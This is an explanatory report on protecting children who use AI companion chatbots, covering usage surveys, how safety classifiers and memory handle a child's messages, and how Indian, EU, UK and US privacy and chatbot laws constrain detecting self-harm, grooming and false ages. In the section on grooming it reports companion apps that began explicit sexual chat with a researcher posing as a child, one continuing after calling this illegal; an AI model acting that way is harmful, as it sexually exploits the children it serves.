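# Protecting minors who use AI companions when the law restricts monitoring children

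## What are AI companions, and why does protecting children involve watching them?

An AI companion is a chatbot that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The user talks to it by text or voice and often picks its name and personality. Companies sell some of these chatbots as friends or romantic partners, but people also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT in the same way. Many users are children, which here means anyone under 18.

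New laws increasingly require these services to notice when a young user is suicidal, when someone is grooming a child for sex, and when a user has given a false age. To notice these things, a service has to observe its users. But data protection law limits or forbids tracking children and profiling them (roughly, using their data automatically to work out something about them). A service with young users has to satisfy both sets of rules.

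### Apps, characters and general chatbots

*The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes companions as chatbots "designed for personalised, emotionally engaging interactions". This description best fits dedicated apps such as Character.AI, Replika, Chai and Nomi. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, counted more than 100 companions by early 2025, many of them free. In a UNICEF interview, *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025), Samia Firmino, who spent a year researching such apps, says they stand out because they recall personal details, send messages and voice notes unprompted, and describe emotions to create a sense of intimacy.

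Other companions are built into social networks. Snapchat's My AI is in the same app that teenagers use to talk to school friends. *The Rise of AI Companions*, a policy brief from the Toronto children's hospital SickKids, gives the example of an isolated child who turns to My AI instead of to peers. The brief also mentions talking toys.

General chatbots are harder to classify. SickKids separates companions from "task-oriented" systems like ChatGPT by their enhanced memory, emotional affirmation and intimacy. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a survey report for eSafety, sorts products by how companies market them, which puts My AI among the "assistants" with ChatGPT and Gemini. It acknowledges that the line is blurring, because assistants now have memory and personalisation too. For child protection, how a child uses a product matters more than how it is marketed,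 so ChatGPT counts as a companion for a child who confides in it every night.

### How many children use them

Published figures for how many children use AI companions or chatbots range from about 3% to 72%, and much of the spread comes from how the question was worded. The highest figure comes from Michael Robb's team at Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children and media, which asked teenagers about "AI companions" by name. The researcher Jacqueline Nesi warned that this figure may be slightly inflated if teenagers counted any chatbot, according to Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*. The lowest figure comes from a much narrower question. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had used chatbots for mental health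 support.

Asking about activities works better than asking about labels. Three 2026 reports take this approach: *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, for the Pew Research Center), *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media), and *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (Ofcom, the UK communications regulator).

| Source | Sample | Findings |
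|---|---|---|
| Robb | US, 1,060 teenagers aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | 72% had used an "AI companion"; 33% used one for social interaction and relationships |
| McClain and colleagues | US, 1,458 teenagers aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | 64% used chatbots; 16% had done so for casual conversation, 12% for emotional support or advice |
| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, 1,950 children aged 10–17, February–March 2026 | 78% had used an assistant, 8% a companion app; half of assistant users had a personal or social purpose |
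| Common Sense Media | US, 1,204 children aged 9–17, March 2026 | 67% had used chatbots; 37% of AI users had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI |
| Ofcom | UK, children aged 8–17, published May 2026 | 56% used AI; 11% had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend" |

Some of these percentages are shares of AI users rather than of all children, so they need converting before they can be compared. Common Sense Media's 37% of AI users is about 32% of all the children in the sample, and only 13% of AI users discussed their feelings weekly or more often. Ofcom's summary gives the 11% as a share of all children, but its full report gives it as a share of AI users, which would make it about 6% of all children. In Australia, 22% of those who had used either kind of product had chatted about feelings or challenges, or roughly 17% of everyone surveyed. The Australian sample came from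 an opt-in online panel, which is weaker evidence than a random sample. Still, read cautiously, the American and Australian figures suggest that between one in ten and one in three children have taken feelings or personal problems to a chatbot.

Most children who discuss their feelings with AI do so on general assistants. Herbert and colleagues found that 20% of assistant users and 23% of companion-app users had discussed their feelings, and assistant users outnumber companion-app users almost ten to one. Rules that cover only dedicated companion apps would therefore miss most of these children.

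The largest recent survey, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, included adults as well as minors, questioning more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion. Those who had were lonelier, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness led to the use or the use led to loneliness.

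Vulnerable children rely on these products more. In the Australian survey, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion app. Internet Matters (2025), a British online safety charity, found that 12% of children who use chatbots talk to them because they have no one else to speak with.

### What a service may need to notice

Adults often hear nothing about these conversations. Only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion app knew about it, according to Herbert and colleagues, compared with 85% of parents whose child had used an assistant. Common Sense Media found that 53% of children who had seen something unsuitable from a chatbot had not told a trusted adult. That leaves the service, the only other party to the conversation, which may need to detect three things.

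Self-harm is the most urgent risk. Families have sued over deaths that followed conversations with chatbots. For example, a 15-year-old girl who usually chats about football might write late one night that everyone would be better off without her, without using the word "suicide" or asking for help.

Sexual grooming means building a child's trust in order to abuse the child sexually. The familiar kind of groomer is an adult. For example, a boy might tell his AI companion that a man he met in a game wants photos and has asked him to keep it secret. The chatbot can also make sexual advances itself. When Firmino told companion apps that she was a child, some began explicit sexual conversations at once, and one continued even after it said this was illegal. According to eSafety, repeated sexualised chat can also make a child easier for a human predator to groom later.

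A false age undermines the other protections. For example, a ten-year-old who enters 1996 as their birth year will get adult settings. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of American nine-year-olds have used these products, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. Not all of those children lied, since some chatbots work without an account. But 5% of the Australian children had used a tool whose terms require users to be at least 18. eSafety examined four companion services and found that none had robust age checks; Character.AI has since removed chat from its version for under-18s.

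### The path of one message

When the 15-year-old sends her message, a typical service handles it roughly as follows, though details vary between services. Almost every step creates or keeps some data about her.

1. On her phone, the app records what she types and usually keeps a copy of the chat so that she can scroll back. The first record of the message is therefore on her own device.
2. The app sends the text to the company's server, along with her account number, the time and her network address. Encryption protects the message on the way, but the company can normally read it on arrival. From here on, the company holds a message that it can tie to her.
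3. The server assembles the text that the model will receive. A language model carries nothing over from one reply to the next, so each time the service gives it a fresh bundle: the company's instructions, the character's description, recent messages, and any saved notes about the user. The bundle is temporary, but it can hold far more about the girl than her latest sentence.
4. A safety classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories, scores the message, the chatbot's reply, or both. The output might be "self-harm risk, 0.83". This is new data about her.
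5. The service writes the message and the reply to a log, often with the score. How long the log lasts depends on the company's policy and on the law.
6. If the product has persistent memory, the service may save a note for later chats, such as "fell out with her best friend, feels like a burden". The note can outlast the conversation it came from.
7. If the score is high enough, a human reviewer may open the conversation. The review leaves a case record, and a stranger has now read what she wrote.

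The score in step 4 is an inference about the girl's mental health, drawn from words she may have thought private. Unlike the information around it, she never supplied it. A service can discard the score as soon as it has used it to change the reply, or attach it to her account for years. These two choices affect her privacy very differently.

Companies also use logs and memories for purposes other than safety. Firmino found companion apps collecting photos, voice notes, location and health details, and some of the companies admitted using what people shared to train models or improve advertising. A company that already keeps a child's confessions to make its product more engaging has a weak argument that privacy prevents it from checking them for signs of danger. But the law may still not let it reuse the same records for safety.

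### One conversation or many

Session-level detection judges risk only from the current conversation. This is enough if the girl's message is alarming in itself. The classifier flags the message, the chatbot refers her to a crisis line, and the service can delete the risk score when the chat ends.

Longitudinal detection judges risk from a user's conversations over days or weeks. Suppose the girl never writes the alarming sentence. On Monday she mentions that she isn't sleeping. The following week she says she has left the football team, and a few days later she asks who would look after her dog if she weren't around. A classifier that scores each conversation separately might reasonably flag none of these mild remarks, but a friend who had heard all three would worry. Grooming often develops over time too, from a stranger's friendliness to a secret to a request to move to another app.

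To connect those remarks, the service has to recognise the same child each time and keep something from the earlier chats. A running score or a short list of flags would be enough, and either is less intrusive than a full transcript. But each is still a record of how an identifiable child has been feeling over several weeks.

The two methods overlap somewhat. Some children talk to a companion for hours at a stretch, so a single session can contain a pattern. Persistent memory adds to the overlap, because a session-level classifier can read an old remark that the service puts back into today's bundle.

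A service can also run an output check, which tests the chatbot's reply before the child receives it and blocks content such as sexual material or encouragement to self-harm. This check needs little or no history, and a service can run it on every reply without building a profile of anyone, so it intrudes less on privacy. It would have stopped the explicit replies that Firmino received. But a reply can be harmless while the child is in danger. If the girl asks about her dog and the chatbot suggests a neighbour, a check of the reply alone would not block anything. The service would need to read her words to detect the danger. Digital Watch's *Australian regulator warns AI companions expose children to serious online risks* reports eSafety's finding that most of the four companion services did not consistently monitor inputs or outputs across all their models.

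### False alarms and misses

Any detector makes two kinds of mistakes. It sometimes flags a user who is not at risk (a false alarm) and sometimes fails to flag one who is (a miss). Lowering the score at which it flags users reduces misses but adds false alarms.

When a danger is rare, even a fairly accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. The news article *Three in ten U.S. teens use AI chatbots every day* cites data from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, showing that 0.15% of active users of all ages have conversations about suicide in a given week. At that rate, 150 of every 100,000 users discuss suicide. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would find 135 and miss 15. It would also flag about 1,000 other people, so only about one flag in eight would be right. These accuracy figures are invented, and talking about suicide is not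 the same as being at risk of it, but any detector that looks for something this rare would have the same problem.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the service does next. Showing a helpline number to a child who doesn't need it does very little harm. Sending her conversation to a reviewer, or an alert to her parents, can expose something she had told no one else and may discourage her from confiding again. If the service misses a child who is in danger, she could die. Age checks can make the same two kinds of error, by locking an adult out of adult features or by letting a child use them.

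More history might reduce both kinds of error, since weeks of ordinary chat can make a dark joke less worrying, and two similar remarks can make a mild one more so. But a service can only have that history if it has been observing every child, including the great majority who were never in danger. Observation over time is also what privacy law restricts most when the user is a child. India's data protection law even forbids behavioural monitoring of children, though it doesn't define the term. The girl who asks about her dog is the hard case because the service may be able to recognise the danger only by keeping the kind of record the law forbids.

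## What do data protection laws forbid when the user is a child?

India has the strictest rule. Section 9(3) of its Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 forbids "tracking or behavioural monitoring of children", and the Act counts everyone under 18 as a child. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States give services more freedom to monitor children, under conditions that differ considerably. American federal law, for instance, stops protecting a child's data at 13. Legislators wrote most of these rules with advertisers and social networks in mind, so applying them to a suicidal teenager's chat involves some guesswork.

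### India's ban

The Indian Act applies to any "data fiduciary", meaning whoever decides why and how to process someone's personal data. It extends to companies abroad that offer services to people in India, so an American companion app with Indian users will have to comply. Section 9, in India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), the official text, gives such a company three duties towards a child:

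- Under section 9(1), it must get a parent's "verifiable consent" before it processes any of the child's data.
- Under section 9(2), it must not process data in a way that is likely to harm the child's well-being.
- Under section 9(3), it must not track children, monitor their behaviour or aim targeted advertising at them.

A breach can cost up to 200 crore rupees (2 billion rupees, or roughly US$20 million), according to the government's summary, the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025).

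The consent duty alone would stop a 15-year-old in India from signing up for an AI companion by herself. Economic Laws Practice's *Verifiable consent for processing personal data of children under the DPDP Act* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the age limit covers many teenagers whom other countries treat as independent users. The company must also check that the supposed parent is an identifiable adult. It can do this using details it already holds or identity details that the parent supplies, including through a digital token from an authorised body.

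Parental consent does not lift the monitoring ban. Under Section 9, only the government can do that, either by exempting certain organisations and purposes or by lowering the age limit for a company whose processing is "verifiably safe". A mother can't herself authorise an app to watch her daughter for signs of self-harm. The government does not seem to have lowered the age limit for any company yet. DPDP Wiki's *Children's data and persons with disability under the DPDP Act* (2026), a compliance firm's guide updated that September, found no notification of a lower limit among its sources.

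The ban's scope depends on two terms the Act doesn't define, "tracking" and "behavioural monitoring". In ordinary usage, both suggest observation over time. On that reading, a classifier that scores one alarming message, changes the chatbot's reply and stores nothing is probably not monitoring the girl's behaviour, while a system that keeps a running score from her sleepless Monday to the question about her dog clearly is. But a regulator could take the broader view that reading every message a child sends counts as monitoring her, even if the system stores nothing.

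The ban on monitoring children probably applies even when the motive is to protect them. The government gave schools express permission to monitor pupils for their safety, which schools would not need if the ban didn't cover protective monitoring.

### Whether self-harm detection fits an exemption

The Fourth Schedule to the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025 exempts schools and everything else it lists from the consent duty and the monitoring ban, within stated limits. DPDP Wiki's *Fourth Schedule* reproduces the schedule.

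Part A exempts certain kinds of organisation. Clinics, mental health establishments and healthcare professionals may process a child's data to provide health services, to the extent needed to protect the child's health. Allied health professionals may do so to support treatment they have recommended. Schools may monitor pupils for educational activities or safety, crèches and day-care centres may monitor children for safety, and school transport operators may track a child's location during the journey.

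Companion apps are not on this list. Calling a chatbot a wellness service would probably not exempt it, because the schedule takes its definitions from Indian health statutes, and the Mental Healthcare Act 2017 defines a mental health establishment as a place where patients stay for care. A chatbot that a hospital runs for its patients, or a school for its pupils, would have a stronger claim because the exemption would belong to the institution. So it might be lawful to monitor the same girl's messages on her school's chatbot but not on one she downloaded herself.

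Part B exempts purposes, and any company can rely on it. Three of its items might cover a companion that looks for self-harm.

Item 1 covers powers, functions and duties in a child's interests "under any law for the time being in force in India". Economic Laws Practice's *Processing of children's personal data under the DPDP Act* (2025) summarises this as complying with any law in the interest of the child. Under either wording, the company must rely on an Indian law, so neither its own safety policy nor an American statute requiring chatbots to respond to suicidal talk is enough. India's Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act 2012 requires anyone who knows of a sexual offence against a child, or fears one is likely, to report it. That would support passing on what the boy wrote about the man who wants photos, but it would be a stretch to read a duty to report what one knows as a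 duty to search every child's chats. If India required companions to detect suicide risk, item 1 would clearly apply.

Item 5 is more promising. It covers processing that is necessary to keep from a child any information, service or advertisement likely to harm her well-being. Checking the chatbot's replies fits almost perfectly, since a reply is information. Reading the child's messages may also fit where the service can't tell whether a reply is harmful without knowing what she asked. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on the Processing of Personal Data of Children*, from DSCI, an Indian industry body for data security, labels this item "Harm Prevention", which sounds broad enough to cover self-harm detection in general.

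The wording is narrower than the label. It permits processing to keep something away from a child, whereas a company that detects suicide risk usually wants to give her something, such as a helpline number, a gentler reply or a person to talk to. The company could argue that the companion itself becomes a harmful service once a child is suicidal, and that it must keep scoring her risk to know when to block her access. That argument might work, but it would mean that the law more clearly allows a company to watch a suicidal child in order to cut her off than in order to help her, which can't be what anyone intended.

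Item 6 covers confirming that a user is not a child, as well as the checks on parents, so it clearly allows some form of age check. It does not cover self-harm detection, and a company that collected chats to estimate age could not rely on this item to search them for signs of distress.

The exemptions are narrower than the government's summary suggests. The summary describes parental consent as unnecessary for "essential services such as healthcare, education or real-time safety", but the schedule has no general exemption for real-time safety. Item 4 covers a child's real-time location, which could help an ambulance find the girl but does not permit a company to analyse what she writes.

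### Emergencies, crimes and the duty not to harm

Outside the schedule, a company might turn to section 7 of the Act, which lists uses of data that need no consent. Section 7(f) covers "responding to a medical emergency" that threatens someone's life or immediately threatens their health. Whether it applies to children is disputed. Komal Thacker, a lawyer writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that companies effectively can't rely on section 7 for minors, because section 9 requires parental consent. The schedule gives this some support, because Part B has a separate item for public benefits under section 7(b). That item would be largely redundant if section 7 already removed the need for a parent's consent.

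The opposing argument is that section 7(f) protects the life of "any other individual" as well as the user, with no age limit, and that Parliament is unlikely to have wanted a company to find a parent before responding to an overdose. A further government order may now decide the question. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reported in October that the order clarifies the consent requirements for children, so any reading of section 7 must rest on the order's exact wording.

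Winning this point would not help a company much, because Section 7 replaces consent but does not lift the ban on monitoring. The section also covers responding to an emergency, which is different from scoring every child's messages in case one turns up.

The exemption for detecting grooming is stronger. Section 17(1)(c) exempts a company from almost all of the duties in section 9's chapter when it processes data "in the interest of prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution of any offence". Soliciting sexual photos from a child is an offence, so a service that looks for adults doing so has a good textual argument that section 9 doesn't apply at all. A court might still read the exemption narrowly, since otherwise any company could monitor every child by citing crime prevention. The argument is weaker for suicide, because India's new criminal code, in force since July 2024, dropped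 the general offence of attempting suicide. Abetting a child's suicide remains a crime, so section 17 might cover looking for someone who is urging the girl on, but not looking for signs that she is suicidal.

Section 9(2) forbids processing data in ways likely to harm a child, and DPDP Wiki notes that the Fourth Schedule's exemptions don't apply to it. It covers safety measures too, so an alert that exposes a child to a violent parent could breach it. But chatting with a suicidal child also involves processing her data, and a service that carries on without safety checks could be causing the harm that section 9(2) forbids. A company could therefore face a complaint under section 9(2) for failing to notice her distress, or under section 9(3) for the monitoring needed to notice it. DSCI (2025) calls the rules in section 9 "absolute prohibitions". That overstates the monitoring ban, which has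 exemptions, but is close to right for the duty not to harm.

None of this binds anyone yet, because the government's notification brings section 9 into force eighteen months after mid-November 2025. DPDP Wiki's *Section 9* gives the date as 13 May 2027, Latham & Watkins' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 vs the GDPR* gives 12 May, and Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules* gives 14 May. The dates seem to differ because some sources count from the notification's date and others from its publication. The Data Protection Board will enforce the Act, and in late November 2026 Verma (2026) was still asking, in the headline of *DPDP Dilemma*, whether the Board was ready. Until the Board or a court decides a case, any reading of "behavioural monitoring" is a prediction of how they will interpret it.

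### The EU: a suicide-risk score is probably health data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not ban all monitoring of children. Whether monitoring is lawful depends on what a company infers about the child, which legal ground it has, and what it does with the result.

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health or behaviour. The definition doesn't require observation over time, so scoring a single message for self-harm risk is probably profiling in Europe, even if it isn't behavioural monitoring in India. Checking the chatbot's output mostly avoids profiling because it evaluates the chatbot rather than the child.

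The score is probably also health data, which the GDPR protects more strongly than most other information. Article 4(15) defines health data as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveals information about their health status. A score of "Self-harm risk, 0.83" attached to a girl's account appears to meet that definition.

EU case law makes it hard for a company to argue that its risk score isn't health data because the classifier only sorts sentences and diagnoses nobody, or because the girl might be writing a story. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that data can fall under the stricter rules even when it reveals sensitive facts only by inference. In its 2023 judgment on Meta and the German competition authority, the court added that these rules apply whether or not the information is correct and whether or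 not the company was trying to learn it. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, although the buyer might have wanted them for someone else. None of these cases involved a chatbot or a risk score, so we can only say that the score is probably health data. The argument is weakest when the service never links the score to an account and discards it within seconds.

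The company would face this problem even without safety checks. If the girl writes that she can't sleep and wants to die, her message is health data, and the company processes it just by having the chatbot answer.

To process health data, a company needs both a legal ground under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. The grounds and exceptions only partly overlap.

| Ground | Article 6, for any personal data | Article 9, for health data | Difficulty for self-harm detection |
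|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Consent, from a parent if the child is under the national age limit (13 to 16) | Explicit consent | The family can refuse or withdraw it |
| Vital interests | Protecting someone's life | The same, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent | Suits an emergency better than routine scoring |
| A law | A duty under EU or national law | Substantial public interest, on the basis of EU or national law | Needs a suitable statute, and countries differ |
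| Legitimate interests | The company's or another party's interests, unless the child's rights outweigh them | No equivalent | Not enough for health data |

Legitimate interests would be the natural legal ground for a safety feature meant to prevent a child's death, but Article 9 has no equivalent. Its vital-interests exception applies when a child's life is in danger and she can't consent. It is hard to apply to the thousands of other children whom the service must score to find her. In practice that leaves explicit consent or a national law, and the child in most danger may be the least likely to consent.

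The GDPR's recitals explain its articles but are not binding. Recital 38 says children should have special protection when companies build user profiles of them, but it also says counselling services offered directly to a child should not need a parent's consent. That exception might cover a crisis-support feature, but adding a helpline number to a romantic companion does not make it a counselling service.

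Article 22 also limits what the company can do with the score, because it restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Showing the girl a helpline number has no such effect. Locking her account might, and automatically telling her parents or the police very likely does. Where such a decision uses health data, the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Recital 71 states that measures of this kind should not concern a child. But European data protection authorities concluded in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that the recital is not an absolute ban, and gave protecting a child's welfare as an example of when such a decision may be necessary.

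A company can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, provided that the person considers the case and doesn't simply approve the score. But this means a stranger reads the girl's messages.

These articles may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package, and Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* notes that the EU's data protection bodies have since published a joint opinion on it.

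### What the Digital Services Act adds

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to provide a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. It also bans advertising based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. This is the closest EU law comes to India's ban, but it covers only advertising. Under Article 28(3), platforms do not have to process extra personal data just to work out whether a user is a minor.

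The Act may not cover every companion. It defines an "online platform" as a service that stores information from users and spreads it to the public. A site where users publish characters for others to talk to could qualify, as could a social network with a chatbot, but a private one-to-one companion may not. The Act also largely exempts small companies.

The Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 explain how platforms can meet Article 28. They recommend private accounts by default, age checks proportionate to the risk, and recommendation systems that don't depend on recording most of what a minor does. They also advise against turning on AI chatbots for minors by default or steering minors towards them. Neither Article 28 nor the guidelines supply the missing exception for health data. A duty to provide "safety" gives a company a reason to look for suicide risk, but a court would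 probably require a more specific law to authorise scoring children's mental health.

### The UK's safeguarding grounds

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since added what the European version lacks, namely grounds written for safeguarding children.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a statutory Children's Code for online services that under-18s are likely to use. Services must keep profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason to switch it on, taking account of the child's best interests. They must also protect children from any harmful effects of profiling. The code distinguishes profiling for safeguarding, preventing sexual abuse or checking age from profiling to recommend content, and services need not always let children turn off those first three kinds. Breaking the code is not in itself unlawful, but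 the ICO and the courts must take the code into account.

Schedule 1 of the Data Protection Act 2018 contains the exception for health data. A company may process such data without consent to protect a child's well-being, or to protect the child from physical, mental or emotional harm, if this is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. The company must also show that the child can't consent, that it can't reasonably be expected to get consent, or that asking for consent would undermine the protection. It must keep a written policy on how it uses the data.

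This fits the girl's case well once she is in danger. It fits routine scoring less well, because a company that asks new users to accept its terms can hardly claim it had no chance to ask about safety monitoring. Its better argument is that letting children opt out would defeat the purpose of monitoring, since a child who plans to hurt herself has a strong reason to refuse.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a ground for processing under Article 6. Wiggin's *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains that since 5 February 2026 companies have been able to rely on "recognised legitimate interests", which include safeguarding vulnerable individuals and detecting crime, without having to weigh them against the user's own interests. Under the Act, every child counts as vulnerable for this purpose. But the processing must still be necessary, and companies that process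 health data must still meet the separate condition in the 2018 Act.

The same Act relaxed the UK's limits on automated decisions, but kept tighter ones for decisions that use health data. So an automatic alert to the girl's parents remains risky in the UK too. Under the Act, online services that children are likely to use must also consider children's needs when designing how they handle data. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* describes this as a clear departure from the EU, which has no equivalent design duty specific to children. *New UK data law*, by the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity that campaigned for the changes, adds that new codes of practice will cover AI and automated decisions. Those codes could settle some of the questions about companions that the statutes leave open.

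Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (2026) reports the ICO's position that every age-check method processes personal data and so needs a lawful basis, must be proportionate and must collect no more than necessary. British children can consent to an online service's use of their data from age 13, but the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations about that age. Raising it would involve parents in more of these decisions, but would matter less for safety monitoring that relies on the safeguarding grounds, which don't depend on consent.

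### The United States: a line at 13

The main US federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), protects children under 13. It applies to services aimed at them and to general services whose operators actually know a user is that young. These services must notify a parent and get verifiable consent before collecting the child's personal information, including anything the child types that the service can link to an account. With that consent, COPPA does not forbid the service from monitoring the child for signs of danger, even over months, whereas a parent in India cannot authorise such monitoring.

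Without consent, a service can collect or use little data for a child's safety. One exception lets it collect the child's and parent's names and contact details to protect the child's safety. This exception would help a company reach a parent in an emergency, but it doesn't cover a history of the child's moods. Another lets a service use technical identifiers for its internal operations, including security, if it doesn't build a profile of the child.

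The Federal Trade Commission amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave most companies until April 2026 to comply. A service now needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Commission specified that disclosure for training AI is not integral. Services must also have a written retention policy and may not keep children's data indefinitely. The rule now covers biometric data such as voiceprints and face templates, which affects voice companions and some age checks. For safety monitoring, the retention limit matters most. A company could keep a few weeks of risk flags if it can explain why it needs them, but it can no longer keep them just because they might be useful later.

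COPPA has nothing to offer the 15-year-old. Her data has only whatever protection general consumer law and her state provide, and states vary widely.

New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, goes further than most such laws. It covers users under 18 when a service knows their age or is primarily directed at minors. For children under 13, it follows COPPA. For those aged 13 to 17, a company may process personal data only with the teenager's own informed consent or when strictly necessary for a purpose the statute lists, such as complying with the law or protecting someone's vital interests.

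Both purposes could support self-harm detection. Where a state chatbot law requires a service to respond to suicidal talk, reading messages to detect it counts as legal compliance. The vital-interests purpose applies even when the user is able to consent, unlike the GDPR's exception for health data. The "strictly necessary" standard is harder to apply. Reading the girl's current message surely meets it, but to keep three weeks of her remarks, the company would have to show that checking each conversation on its own misses children whom a longer record would catch.

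The table shows how each law applies to a companion service. Some of the grounds in the middle column come from the wording of a statute, and no court has tested them on a chatbot.

| Law | Forbidden outright | Allowed with a safety ground | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, under 18 (from May 2027) | Targeted advertising; processing likely to harm well-being; monitoring over time without an exemption | Blocking harmful replies; confirming age; detecting offences such as grooming | Self-harm checks within one conversation; a running score used to block harm; the medical-emergency ground |
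| EU | Profiling-based advertising to known minors on online platforms; using health data without an Article 9 exception | Responding to a threat to life when the child can't consent; scoring with explicit consent or under a suitable national law | Routine scoring without explicit consent; automatic alerts to parents |
| UK, under 18 | Using health data without a legal condition | Necessary safeguarding, even without consent | Whether scoring every child is "necessary"; whether the company should have asked first |
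| US federal law, under 13 | Collecting data without parental consent or an exception; keeping it indefinitely | Monitoring with parental consent; using contact details to protect a child | How long a service may keep risk flags |
| New York, ages 13 to 17 | Processing that is neither strictly necessary for a listed purpose nor based on consent | Protecting vital interests; complying with another law | Whether a record across several weeks is "strictly necessary" |

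## What do the new chatbot laws require services to detect?

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, and all twelve require services to detect when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the laws of New York, California and Hawaii as already in force. The laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

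California and New York each adopted a second, stricter law in autumn 2026. California's law allows a service to use what a child said on earlier days to judge what she says now when her safety requires it, but the wording of New York's law seems to forbid this.

### What the twelve laws share

Each of the twelve laws requires a protocol for detecting suicidal talk and referring the user to a crisis service. Most don't allow a company to offer the chatbot without one. Several extend the protocol to other dangers, such as severe emotional crises, violence to others or eating disorders. The laws mostly leave the detection method to the company, although Hawaii's requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation.

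A service can probably meet this shared duty with session-level detection, so it does not have to keep a history of the user's moods.

Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require protocols that escalate the response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Under Oregon's law, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has given her crisis resources, the provider must offer "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice. The service must therefore keep track of at least whether it has already referred her. This is easy within one chat, but if she returns the next evening, the service needs a record that outlasts the conversation. A dated flag might be enough, without storing any of her words.

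Most of the laws cover only chatbots that have human-like features and can sustain a relationship, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation. Since most children who confide in AI use general assistants, the broader definition reaches many more of them.

Ten of the twelve laws give minors extra protection, usually only when the provider knows or has reason to know that the user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia also require providers to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages. Georgia limits this duty to cases where it is proportionate to the risk that a child will reach sexually explicit features.

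The laws do much less about adults who groom children. Many require reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual content for minors, which services can do by checking its output. But neither California nor New York requires a service to detect when a boy writes that a man he met in a game wants photos. California's new law comes closest, because it requires companies to explain how their chatbot responds when it detects a "covered harm" to a child. But it covers only harms "caused by the child's use of a companion chatbot", which excludes grooming by the man in the game.

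### California: from SB 243 to Adam's Law

California's first companion law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and to publish details of it. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. SB 243 also lets injured people sue, which could lead to large damages claims, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

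Governor Gavin Newsom signed the second law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. It keeps the protocol for users of all ages and replaces the three duties towards minors with a much longer list. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The statute sets no later date for deleting the old duties (text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), so for six months a Californian 15-year-old may have only the protections that SB 243 gives to adults.

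Under Adam's Law, a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Apps will mostly determine age by requesting an age signal, which is an age range supplied by the phone's operating system or app store. If no signal is available, such as when someone uses a chatbot in a web browser, the company must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's proposed regulations under that law do not accept a user's own statement of age.

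Applying the child settings to everyone is the more private option because it requires no age data, but adults would have those settings until the company actually knew they were adults. A company that excludes children avoids most of the law's requirements, but it still has to determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so.

### Memory off, except for safety

Adam's Law requires "persistent conversational memory" to be off by default on a child's account, and only a parent can turn it on. But the law's definition of this memory excludes "the use of information necessary to ensure the child's safety". A companion could therefore be unable to bring up a child's argument with a best friend last week, even though a safety classifier behind it could still use that information.

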